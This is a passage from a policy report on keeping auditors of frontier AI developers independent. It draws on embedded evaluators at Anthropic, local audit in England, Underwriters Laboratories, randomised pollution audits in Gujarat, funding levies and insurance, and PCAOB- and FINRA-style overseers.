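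Lilian Edwards called the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture," meaning that evaluators would come to see things as the company's staff do. There is some evidence for this from bank supervision. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to examine its supervision of large banks. His 2009 report describes supervisors who deferred too much to the banks they oversaw. One person told him that capture had set in within three weeks of starting the job.

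Keeping auditors at a distance also has drawbacks. In *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (2021), Gopalan, Kalda and Manela found that after an American bank regulator closed some of its field offices, the banks those offices had supervised took on more debt and became more likely to fail, compared with nearby banks whose supervisors' offices stayed open. Supervisors nearby presumably noticed things that did not appear in the paperwork. Frontier developers produce even more information that an outsider would miss, so embedding evaluators seems worth the risk if people who do not work at the company review their conclusions.

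A more serious weakness in the comparison with banks is that embedded evaluators without legal powers are closer to invited observers than to bank supervisors. A bank cannot legally send its government supervisors away, and they can order it to change its behaviour. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, described the new access as permanent, but Gyges points out that Anthropic could revoke it.

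### What has happened since September

Anthropic acted on the proposal within a week, announcing a partnership with Accenture, a large consulting company, on 18 September. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). That comes to $200 million a year each, 40 times what METR wanted for one of its areas of work. Anthropic acknowledged that there were not yet any standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

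Accenture also makes money by helping businesses use AI. In December 2025 it formed a business group with Anthropic and agreed to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Anthropic's models. If Accenture's evaluators found a serious flaw in those models, the finding could hurt another part of the company. Accenture may be able to separate its evaluators from the business group, but METR does not have this conflict of interest.

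On 15 October Anthropic announced that a six-person METR team had begun receiving employee-like access. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic could not veto the team's publications. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, as an evaluator and mentions early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the companies they evaluate.

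METR's November review is an early sign of what auditors can achieve with deep access. METR read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report, along with other confidential data. The public version said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was technically consistent with that number, but only someone who had seen the private report could tell how close the estimate was to two.

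Anthropic could remove any information from the review that was not already public, a wider right than Amodei proposed in September. METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had used that right and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing information. That is much better than silent redaction, although readers still have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they cannot see.

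In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, doubts that evaluators are ready to verify safety. She argues that companies do not make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and that the science of losing control of AI is very young. If she is right, evaluators should spend more of their time making evidence public and less giving verdicts. Nonprofit, for-profit and government evaluators would all face this problem.

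In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) included embedded evaluators among five principles for a law on frontier AI. A law could stop companies from cutting off evaluators whose results they dislike. Until Congress passes one, evaluators' access at Anthropic depends on the company's goodwill and on how much removing them would hurt its reputation.

### England's Audit Commission

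One of the main problems with private auditors is that a client who dislikes its auditor can hire a friendlier one. England once had a public body that prevented this for local councils. From 1983 the Audit Commission chose every council's auditor and set the fees. By 2010 its own staff did about 70 percent of the audits and private firms did the rest.

In August 2010 the local government minister, Eric Pickles, announced that he would abolish the commission. He argued that it had grown too costly and answered more to central government than to local people, and he expected to save £50 million a year. Many councils had also resented its performance inspections. The commission transferred its audit work to private firms in 2012 and closed in March 2015. Public Sector Audit Appointments, a nonprofit company set up by the councils' national association, took over choosing auditors. Councils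 could choose their own instead, but very few did.

The system then broke down. Auditors finished 87 percent of audits on time for the financial year 2017–18, 57 percent for 2018–19 and 45 percent for 2019–20. For 2022–23 they finished only five of 467 on time, about 1 percent, and the number of overdue audits reached 918. The deadlines changed during this period, so the figures are not perfectly comparable, but those changes do not explain a fall that large.

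The timing gives some support for blaming the abolition. The commission's contracts ran out after the 2017–18 audits, and fees under the next contracts were 23 percent lower. In his 2020 review of local audit, Tony Redmond found a fragile market and no single body responsible for making the system work.

But other changes at about the same time also contributed to the backlog. After the construction company Carillion collapsed in January 2018, the regulator demanded more thorough audits, including of the value of council buildings and pensions. Some auditors left the field. Councils had cut their finance departments, so more accounts arrived late or with mistakes, and the pandemic made the delays worse. Since these causes overlapped, nobody can say how much of the backlog the Audit Commission would have prevented. It might at least have noticed the shortage of auditors earlier and moved its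 own staff to the councils with the worst delays.

In 2024 the government set final deadlines for auditors to finish old audits. Auditors met many of them by issuing disclaimers, statements that they had not done enough work to reach an opinion. This reduced the backlog but gave the public little assurance about the accounts. In December 2024, 14 years after a minister in an earlier government decided that a central audit body was unnecessary, the government proposed a new public body, the Local Audit Office, to oversee the system and appoint auditors.

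The most useful lesson for AI is that a government auditor can outlast any client, but a single minister can decide to close it, and its experienced staff may be gone by the time another minister wants to reopen it. If a government moved AI evaluation to private firms, rebuilding the expertise later would probably also be expensive.

### From Underwriters Laboratories to UL Solutions

Underwriters Laboratories (UL) shows how far a nonprofit tester can grow. William Merrill, an electrical inspector, founded it in Chicago in 1894 with money from fire insurers, who had to pay when faulty wiring burned down a building. Its mark later became familiar on American appliances. For most of its history, UL was a nonprofit paid by the manufacturers whose products it tested.

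UL's nonprofit status did not prevent it from approving a product that didn't work. In 1998 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission announced the replacement of about 8.4 million Omega fire sprinklers, a type UL had approved, because they might fail in a fire. One failure in a century of testing is weak evidence about UL's general quality.

In 2012 UL moved its testing business into a for-profit subsidiary, now called UL Solutions. The subsidiary could expand abroad and buy other companies more easily, while separate nonprofits continued to do research and write standards. In April 2024 the nonprofit parent raised $946 million by selling shares in UL Solutions on the New York Stock Exchange, and it kept most of the votes.

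The benefits of this arrangement are that the testing company can raise money from investors, its profits can pay for public research, and its nonprofit parent can still overrule the other shareholders. But those shareholders want growth, and the parent also benefits when the company earns more from its clients. There is no good evidence that UL's tests became more lenient after the change. Clients paid for the tests both before and after, so comparing the two periods would reveal little about the effect of being paid by clients.

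UL kept its testing business nonprofit for 118 years, whereas Apollo Research announced its conversion to a for-profit less than three years after its launch in 2023. A law that favoured nonprofit auditors would need rules for those that convert. It could, for example, require them to apply for approval again, so that an organisation could not earn trust as a charity and then use it to make money for investors.

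### Comparing the three kinds of auditor

| | Nonprofit evaluator | Government institute | For-profit firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | No shareholders, but needs donors and good relations with developers | Needs no clients, but politicians can change its priorities or silence it | Needs clients, and may sell them other services |
| Access | Mostly voluntary, so a developer can withdraw it | Can have security clearances, and legal powers if legislators grant them | Set by contract, or by law where an audit is compulsory |
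| Scale | Small, and grows only as fast as donations and hiring allow | Depends on the budget: about $10 million a year in the US and eight times that in the UK | Can raise money and hire quickly, but still lacks frontier specialists |
| Staff pay | High at METR, but with no shares to offer | Usually limited by public pay rules | Can include bonuses and shares |
| Continuity | At risk if donors lose interest or the organisation converts to a company | Can last for decades, but a new government can close it | Lasts while the work is profitable |
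| Accountability | To its board and donors; the public relies on what it discloses | To ministers and legislators, though secrecy can weaken this | To owners and clients, and to courts or professional bodies where they have authority |

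## Which ways of paying auditors could reduce their dependence on the companies?

In the best-tested remedy, someone other than the audited company chooses the auditor, a common fund pays the auditor a fixed fee, and some of the work is re-checked. In the Indian state of Gujarat, this combination cut false pollution reports by about 80 percent. AI developers could easily afford something similar, but an audit of a frontier AI system is much harder to re-check than a pollution reading. Rules that let companies keep hiring their own auditors would be less disruptive, but some are poorly suited to a market with so few developers.

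### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Most hired and paid a private auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and report to the state's pollution regulator. The safeguards looked strict. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, each team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

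None of this worked well. Plants paid about $480 for an audit on average, but proper sampling and laboratory tests cost around $800 at a typical textile factory, so many auditors evidently skipped some of the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, about half the plants, chosen at random, came under new rules:

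- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges re-measured a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

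At plants under the old rules, 29 percent of readings falsely showed that the plant met the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for fine particles from boilers, but the re-checks found that 59 percent did. Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring better firms.

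The plants also polluted less. J-PAL, the research network behind the study, puts the reduction at 28 percent in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. That average depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and the estimated effect shrinks by up to half when the researchers limit the influence of extreme readings. The heaviest polluters made nearly all the cuts. They had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator often cut off the worst offenders' electricity or ordered them to close, but rarely did either to plants slightly over the limit.

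Under the new system, auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just under the limit, and about 30 percent of plants submitted no audit, roughly the same share as before.

Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state in 2015. Software now picks the auditor, and the plant pays a fixed fee. According to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, the new rules also include re-checks but cover only part of what the researchers tested. J-PAL gives no figures for how honest the audits have been since.

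### Random auditors for Italian towns

Duflo and colleagues tested their changes as a package, so they could not measure how much each one contributed. The second-year bonuses seem to have helped, because reported pollution jumped at the affected plants when the bonuses began. But the experiment can't show whether random assignment would have worked without the central fund.

A reform in Italy comes closer to answering that. Mayors used to control which accountants audited their towns' budgets. From December 2012, when an auditor's three-year term ended, a computer drew the next one at random. The town still paid the auditor under the same national pay rules. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli, 2022) compared towns that switched early with towns still waiting for their first random auditor. Budget surpluses rose by 8 percent and debt repayments by 9 percent, mainly because towns collected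 more property tax.

Healthier budgets are only indirect evidence of stricter audits, and these auditors also advised the towns. The draw also cut the share of auditors who lived in the town they audited from 31 percent to less than 1 percent. Even so, the result agrees with the laboratory experiment that separated choosing an auditor from paying one. In 2019 large towns won back the right to choose the head of their audit committees, so such a reform can be hard to keep.

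### What could carry over to AI?

Having an outsider assign the auditor would be the easiest part to copy. Italy could draw from more than 150,000 accountants, whereas a frontier developer might have only three qualified auditors without a conflict of interest. A draw among three is still useful, because the developer could not reject a strict auditor. Each assignment would need to last several years, because auditors need time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues make the same point about financial auditors.

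A fixed fee could also work if it covers the real cost of the audit. In Gujarat, the low price was a warning sign. If a developer paid $100,000 for a whole-company audit, when even the lightest frontier audit costs an estimated $300,000 or more, readers could reasonably suspect that the auditor had done little work.

Re-checks are harder. A second team can repeat an automated test if the developer keeps an unchanged copy of the model, along with the original prompts and settings, but it can't re-measure a judgement that the company's managers take safety seriously. There may also be too few audits for random selection to work well. If there were six audits a year and an inspector had a 20 percent chance of re-checking each one, there would be a 26 percent chance that none would be re-checked. Re-checking a random fifth of the findings in every audit would be better.

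Paying AI auditors for accuracy should probably wait, because many AI risks have no accepted true answer to check their reports against. Gujarat's regulator could compare two measurements of the same chimney. Bonuses for agreeing with a second team would give AI auditors a reason to report whatever they expected that team to say.

Honest reports also need consequences. Gujarat's dirtiest plants faced closure, whereas a bad audit under the Illinois law does not trigger even a fine.

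### Who else could pay?

There are six main alternatives to letting the company hire its auditor. The table describes a typical version of each.

| Source of money | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who sets the fee | New conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy on developers | An independent fund | All developers, by a formula | The fund | Developers may try to control the fund or keep the levy low |
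| Regulator-run pool | The regulator | The audited developer, through the regulator | The regulator | Auditors may try to please the regulator |
| Insurers | The insurer | The insurer, out of the developer's premiums | The insurer and auditor | Insurers care mainly about losses they cover |
| Business customers | A customer or group of customers | The customers | The customers and auditor | Customers care mainly about their own use |
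| Philanthropy | Donors | Donors | Donors, through the size of the grant | Donors have their own beliefs and investments |
| Direct state funding | The government | Taxpayers | The government, through its budget | Politicians may protect companies they favour |

Brundage and colleagues discuss most of these options and find payment by insurers or regulators particularly promising. But they do not recommend any single model yet, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

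Philanthropies and governments already fund most frontier evaluators. This funding means auditors don't have to rely on developers' fees, but they still need access from developers and can still face political pressure. It also leaves donors or taxpayers paying to check risks that the developers create.

### Levies and pools

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) makes the most concrete proposal for a levy. Each leading company would pay 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, or about $10 million to $50 million based on spending of $19 billion to $100 billion per company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them.

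Koivula and Tlaie would ask the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI developers, to start the fund with its members' money. That could be quick, but a voluntary fund would have much the same weakness as a single auditor with a few large clients. If one developer supplied a third of the money and threatened to leave after a bad report, the fund's managers would be under pressure. A compulsory levy would remove that threat, although developers could still lobby for a lower rate.

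A regulator-run pool can charge each developer for its own audit, as long as the money passes through the regulator. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposes a version of this in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026). At first, government examiners would do all the work. Once there were enough accredited private auditors, each developer would have two examinations for each type of risk, one by the government and one by an auditor of the developer's choice. In the final phase, the government would assign a second private auditor in place of its own examiners, though it would still do some examinations itself.

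The two auditors would be a check on each other. If the auditor the developer chose kept reporting fewer problems than the assigned auditor, the regulator could investigate. But passing the fees through a fund does little to protect the chosen auditor's independence, because the developer can still pick a different one next time.

A pool also gives the regulator a great deal of power over auditors' incomes. Stein and colleagues expect auditors appointed by a public body to care about quality because it wins them more work. They also warn that public tendering is inflexible and that many publicly appointed auditors have conflicts of interest from consulting. If the regulator's political superiors wanted good news about AI, auditors might respond to that as readily as they now respond to what clients want.

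A pool might also be more complex than so small an industry needs. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that with roughly five frontier developers, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private market built from scratch.

### How large would a levy have to be?

Using a levy to pay for 300 full-time auditors would cost $225 million a year if each auditor cost $750,000 a year. The $750,000 is more than AVERI budgets per person, to allow for computing power and secure offices. Three hundred auditors should be more than enough for six developers, since the most demanding case in the earlier workforce estimate, a team of 30 inside each company all year, needs about 180 people.

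The levy rate depends on how much the developers spend. The lowest spending figure below is based on the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that defines a "very large" developer partly by AI development spending of at least $10 billion over three years. Six companies at that minimum would together spend $20 billion a year. The other two columns use Koivula and Tlaie's range for capital spending, a broader measure because it includes data centres.

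| Auditors | Yearly cost | Six developers spending $3.3 billion each | Six spending $19 billion each | Six spending $100 billion each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $75 million | 0.38% | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| 300 | $225 million | 1.1% | 0.20% | 0.04% |
| 1,000 | $750 million | 3.8% | 0.66% | 0.13% |

Even in the least favourable column, 300 auditors would cost the developers about 1 percent of their AI spending. Koivula and Tlaie's rate of 0.05 percent would pay for about 76 auditors if each company spent $19 billion, and 400 if each spent $100 billion. Money is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle. A fund that collected $225 million next year, enough for 300 auditors, might not find that many qualified people to hire.

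The bill's definition of spending includes security and evaluation, so a levy based on it would charge a developer more for testing its models more thoroughly. The effect would be small at these rates, and legislators could easily avoid it by exempting that spending.

### Would insurers be stricter?

Weil, a law professor, argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) that AI developers should be required to carry liability insurance. The insurer would either assess the developer or hire an independent evaluator to do it, and would lose money if the assessment were too generous. Weil points out that Underwriters Laboratories earned its authority while it answered to fire insurers. American car insurers still fund an institute that rates car safety.

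This gives the insurer a reason to be strict about losses it would have to cover. Suppose a developer has a 10 percent chance each year of causing $500 million in insured damage. An audit that leads to fixes that halve the risk saves the insurer an average of $25 million a year, so it would gladly pay for a thorough audit.

Insurers have a much weaker incentive to pay for audits that reduce the risk of catastrophes. Suppose there is a 0.1 percent chance each year of a disaster that does $100 billion in damage, and the policy covers only $1 billion. Halving that risk is worth $50 million a year to the public but only $500,000 to the insurer, about the price of one light audit.

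Weil accepts that insurers will not price the most extreme risks properly. He would require them to disclose their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the risks that premiums do not reflect. He also argues that many precautions against ordinary losses, such as stronger containment during tests, make catastrophes less likely too. This argument is convincing for break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, but less so for biological weapons, because a model could give dangerous help for years without causing any smaller losses that would alert an insurer.

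The developer would also choose its insurer. An insurer that demanded few audits and charged low premiums could win a lot of business before a large claim revealed its mistake. Compulsory insurance and strict rules on insurers' reserves would reduce this problem but not remove it.

### Could customers or investors pay?

Businesses that buy AI have a direct interest in whether it works safely. A group of 40 banks could split the cost of a $1 million audit, paying $25,000 each, and choose an auditor that had never worked for the developer. But each bank would save money by letting the other 39 pay, especially if the results became public. If the group kept the report secret to prevent this, the public would get little assurance from it.

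Customers' interests are also narrower than the public's. A bank will want to know whether a model leaks account details, but may not care whether it helps someone make a virus. Governments are the most promising customers because they buy on a large scale and have a duty to the public. Brundage and colleagues recommend including frontier audits in government procurement, with the strictest requirements in areas such as health and defence. A government could go further and choose the auditor itself.

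Investors might pay as well. Brundage told Fortune that investors could demand audits to avoid taking on unknown risks, and that publicly traded AI companies could face lawsuits if they had failed to use auditors and something went wrong. An investor deciding whether to buy shares has good reason to want the truth, but one who already owns them could lose money if the auditor published bad news, and so may prefer a favorable audit. Researchers found this bias in investor-paid credit ratings, so investors would be better at demanding audits than at choosing the auditor.

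### Rules that leave the company paying

Most current laws and bills would let developers go on choosing and paying their auditors. Several rules could limit the damage.

A cap on the share of income an auditor can earn from any one client would be hard to meet in such a small market. Under a 10 percent cap, the stricter of the two limits common in other fields, even an auditor that served all six signatories of the White House accord could get at most 60 percent of its income from them and would need other sources for the rest.

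A specialist with a single developer as a client would have a bigger problem. If the developer paid $2.8 million for one of the deeper audits in the earlier estimate, the auditor would need $25.2 million from other sources to keep that fee within 10 percent of its revenue. Large accounting firms could do this easily, but most frontier specialists could not. A strict cap might therefore push the work towards firms with less technical skill.

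ARI would set the cap according to the size of the market. That is practical, but it would loosen the cap where auditors depend most on each client. It might be better to keep a strict cap for auditors that developers choose and relax it for those that a regulator assigns, since a developer can't threaten to drop an assigned auditor. The cap should also count free use of AI models as income. Otherwise an auditor could accept millions of dollars' worth of free use from one developer and still appear independent.

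**Consulting bans** are easier to apply because contracts and invoices show who sold what to whom. The ban should cover the months before and after the audit, as the EU's rules for online platforms do. Otherwise, a firm could write a mild report in the hope of winning a consulting contract the next month. A ban would stop some large firms from auditing their best clients, but they could still audit other developers.

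Rotating auditors limits how long a friendly relationship can last, but Gujarat's old three-year limit did not prevent false reports. Plants there also chose their next auditor, so every audit firm still had a reason to be known as lenient. Rotation makes more sense when someone other than the audited company picks the replacement.

Changing auditors also takes up audit time, because each new team has to learn how the developer works. Suppose this takes the first eight weeks of a 26-week audit. Teams would then spend 31 percent of their time learning if the auditor changed every year, but 10 percent if it changed every three years. A term of about three years therefore seems reasonable for deep audits, perhaps with a few new people on the team each year.

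**Cooling-off periods.** An auditor who hopes to work for a developer may not want to annoy it. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people moving in either direction between the industry and audit roles, and ARI would also restrict government examiners. Few people would become auditors if they could not earn a living after leaving, so a fund might have to pay them while they wait. If 30 of the 300 auditors in the levy example left for developers each year, and each received $400,000 for a one-year wait, the fund would spend $12 million a year, about 5 percent of its budget.

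If an auditor owns $2 million of a developer's shares and an unfavourable report lowers the share price by 10 percent, the auditor loses $200,000. Disclosing the shareholding makes readers aware of this conflict of interest but does not reduce it. This is a good reason to bar lead auditors from owning such shares, as Brundage and colleagues propose.

The FRONTIER Act would adopt some of these ideas, though developers would still choose their auditors. It would bar a developer and its compliance auditor from having a financial interest in each other. The official who licenses verification organisations would have to write rules on conflicts of interest and make the organisations report where their money comes from.

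### What has AI tried in 2026?

Neither random assignment nor pooled fees seem to have been tried for frontier audits in 2026. Connecticut passed a law in the spring that creates a pilot scheme for AI verification and lets the state approve up to five organisations. Weil reports that their certificates would help companies in court without fully protecting them from lawsuits. Developers would typically choose and pay the organisation, so the pilot will not test a new way of paying. Anthropic likewise chose its own embedded evaluators, including Accenture and METR.

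The White House accord's signatories could test, without waiting for a law, whether auditors are more lenient when the company chooses them. Each company could hire one auditor of its choice and let an outside body assign a second, with the same access and the same questions for both. If choice made no difference, the assigned auditor would be the stricter one about half the time, and the chance of it being stricter at all six companies would be 1 in 64, or 1.6 percent. Five out of six would be less convincing, because the assigned auditor would be stricter at five or more companies by chance about 11 percent of the time. Repeating the trial for a few years would help to detect smaller differences.

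## Who should inspect and discipline the auditors?

The usual model for an overseer of AI auditors is the PCAOB, which inspects the auditors of listed American companies and can bar them from the work. Research suggests that its inspections improve audits. But the US government controls the PCAOB, and since 2025 it has replaced most of the board and cut the budget. An overseer of AI auditors would need protection from politicians as well as from developers and auditors.

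### How the PCAOB works

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after Enron collapsed, is legally a private nonprofit, so it can pay higher salaries than a government agency. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, appoints the board's five members, can remove them, and approves its rules and budget. Only two members may be accountants, so accountants cannot form a majority.

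Listed companies pay most of the PCAOB's costs through a compulsory fee based on their market value, and brokerages pay the rest. An audit firm that dislikes an inspection report therefore can't retaliate by withholding funding.

A firm must register with the PCAOB before it can audit a listed company, but registration is weak evidence of experience. Of the 1,444 registered firms, 863 do no audits that the PCAOB oversees, according to caalley's *Most PCAOB-registered firms don't do audits* (2026).

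The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Inspectors choose most audits by risk and some at random, then check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion when it signed. If it did not, they record a "Part I.A deficiency." The PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on Deloitte that such a deficiency does not necessarily mean the client's accounts were wrong.

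The PCAOB publishes these deficiencies, but it keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret for 12 months. If the firm fixes the problems in that time, they stay secret. The PCAOB (2026) published more of one firm's report in March because the firm had not fixed the problems in time. AI auditors could have a similar period to fix problems before they are made public, except where a fault in their methods casts doubt on a report that people already rely on.

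The PCAOB can fine auditors, bar individuals and revoke a firm's registration. It brought 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51, and its fines fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026).

That decline came during a political struggle over the PCAOB itself. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it as part of a larger bill, but the Senate removed the provision. The PCAOB's chair was forced out that July, and the SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members. In 2026 the new board proposed dropping a rule requiring the largest firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). It also planned to close its office for investors' interests (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate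 and other offices*).

The PCAOB has approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needs the SEC's consent. *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (Umesh, 2026) also reports that the board will focus enforcement on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage. That priority would suit AI badly, because weak safeguards may cause no visible damage for years.

### How often inspectors find bad audits

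*Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency at the six largest firms.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

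Inspectors found that the Big Four accounting firms, taken together, had signed opinions without enough evidence in 12 percent of inspected audits in 2020, 26 percent in both 2022 and 2023, 20 percent in 2024 and 8 percent in 2025. Across all inspected firms, the rate was 46 percent in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024 (Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025)). Inspectors look for risky audits, so these rates probably overstate how common bad audits are. But they show that licensed auditors with detailed standards and a century of practice still often sign opinions without enough evidence.

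The sudden improvement in 2025 is hard to interpret. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) suggests that the board or the SEC may have removed some of the inspectors' findings. It puts the odds of so large an improvement happening by chance at 1 in 14,000. It also notes that the four reports were dated up to nine weeks apart, while the previous year's all had the same date, which may mean that some firms contested their results.

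The post presents this as speculation. Rates also fell sharply at BDO and Grant Thornton, so favouritism towards the Big Four could not explain the whole pattern. Inspectors may also have chosen easier audits. The public cannot tell, because the law keeps firms' challenges to draft reports confidential. An overseer of AI auditors could avoid this problem by publishing how many findings its board removed and why. It could also inspect a random sample each year to make the results comparable.

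In other countries, by contrast, inspection results have worsened. A survey of audit regulators found problems in 26 percent of inspected audits in 2022 and 35 percent in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* (2026). The survey uses a different measure, so it does not show that the American results are wrong.

### Do inspections make audits better?

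To learn whether inspections improve audits, researchers have looked for cases where some auditors were inspected and similar ones were not. They cannot rely on deficiency rates, because a falling rate could mean better audits or weaker inspections.

Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) compares auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. Some foreign governments refused to let in inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Auditors in countries that allowed inspections more often warned that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. Countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that the prospect of inspection makes auditors stricter.

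Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found a similar effect within the United States in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (2017). When inspectors criticised more of a firm's audits of financial controls, the firm became more likely to report weak controls at clients whose accounts turned out to be wrong. In *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020), Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found that share prices responded more strongly to companies' profit announcements after inspections began, which suggests that investors noticed the change too.

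Oversight also drives some auditors out of the market. DeFond and Lennox reported in 2011 that more than 600 small audit firms left after the 2002 reforms. These firms tended to be worse than those that stayed, and their former clients got stricter audits from their new auditors. The exits were good for accounting, which had plenty of other firms, but frontier AI has so few auditors that losing even two good ones because of paperwork would do harm.

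The evidence is encouraging, but PCAOB inspectors have detailed standards to check against. At first, inspectors of AI auditors could mainly check whether an auditor's evidence supported its conclusion and whether its report disclosed what the auditor could not see.

### Designs for an AI overseer

| Design | Who would appoint the board | Who could withdraw an auditor's status | Protection against capture |
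|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB | Several governments | The nonprofit | Mixed funding; many members from outside the AI and audit industries |
| Industry-funded body modelled on FINRA | Undecided, but most members would be independent | Undecided | Independent members and federal oversight |
| Body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Undecided; the companies are considering leaders | Probably the body itself | None announced |
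| Competing private regulators | Each regulator's owners or members | The government, by revoking a licence | Public targets and government checks |
| National accreditation | Varies by country | The accreditation body | Limits on profit and reviews by foreign accreditors |

### A nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB

Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit that would write standards for frontier auditors, accredit them and inspect their work. It could revoke accreditation, fine auditors or refer serious violations for enforcement. Governments would give final approval to its standards.

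Several governments would have the power to appoint and remove board members, so that no single government could take control. If five governments each appointed two members of a ten-member board, a hostile government could replace only two. The SEC has already shown the risk of giving one government this power. A significant share of the board would also need to come from outside the AI and auditing industries, and its funding should come from several sources.

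A board partly chosen by foreign governments probably could not fine American auditors directly, because the US Constitution restricts who can appoint officials with significant federal power. The board could still set shared standards and publish inspection reports, and each government could decide whether to bar auditors who failed inspection. This arrangement would make the board harder to capture, but it would depend on national regulators to enforce its decisions.

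At $750,000 each, the figure used earlier for an auditor, 20 inspectors would cost only $15 million a year, about 4 percent of the PCAOB's budget. But the field is so small that recruiting them could take many of the best people away from audits.

An overseer should avoid relying on deficiency rates when there are so few audits. If inspectors found one of six audits deficient, the rate would be 17 percent, and a single better audit the next year would cut it to zero. Readers would learn more from a description of each fault. Brundage and colleagues also suggest a public tracker showing each developer's lead auditor, safety policies and latest audit conclusions.

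The overseer would also need penalties it could realistically impose. Arthur Andersen's collapse reduced the world's five largest accounting firms to four and made regulators wary of destroying another. If only three organisations could audit frontier developers, banning one might leave a developer with no independent auditor. The overseer could more credibly threaten to bar the individuals responsible, or to make the organisation work under supervision for a year.

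### An industry body modelled on FINRA

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 2026), Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules for American brokerages and can fine or expel them. The SEC supervises it, and the brokerages pay for it.

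AI companies would likewise provide most of the money for Hassabis's body. At first, they would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release. Once the body's tests had proved reliable, no one could deploy a model in the United States unless it had passed them. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that most members would be independent.

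Industry money would let Hassabis's proposed body hire quickly and pay for the computing power that large tests require. But the body would both test models and promote outside auditors to help with the tests. If it had to judge an auditor whose work it had used, it would have a reason to overlook mistakes. A separate inspection department with its own budget would reduce this conflict.

FINRA's record is mixed. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused FINRA of favouring the brokerages that fund it. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said its fines are so low that some large firms find paying them cheaper than following the rules. In the first year that FINRA could label high-risk firms "restricted," it labelled none, though a consulting firm that works on securities lawsuits identified at least 13 that seemed to qualify. FINRA's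 board has more public members than industry members, so an independent majority may not be enough to prevent such problems.

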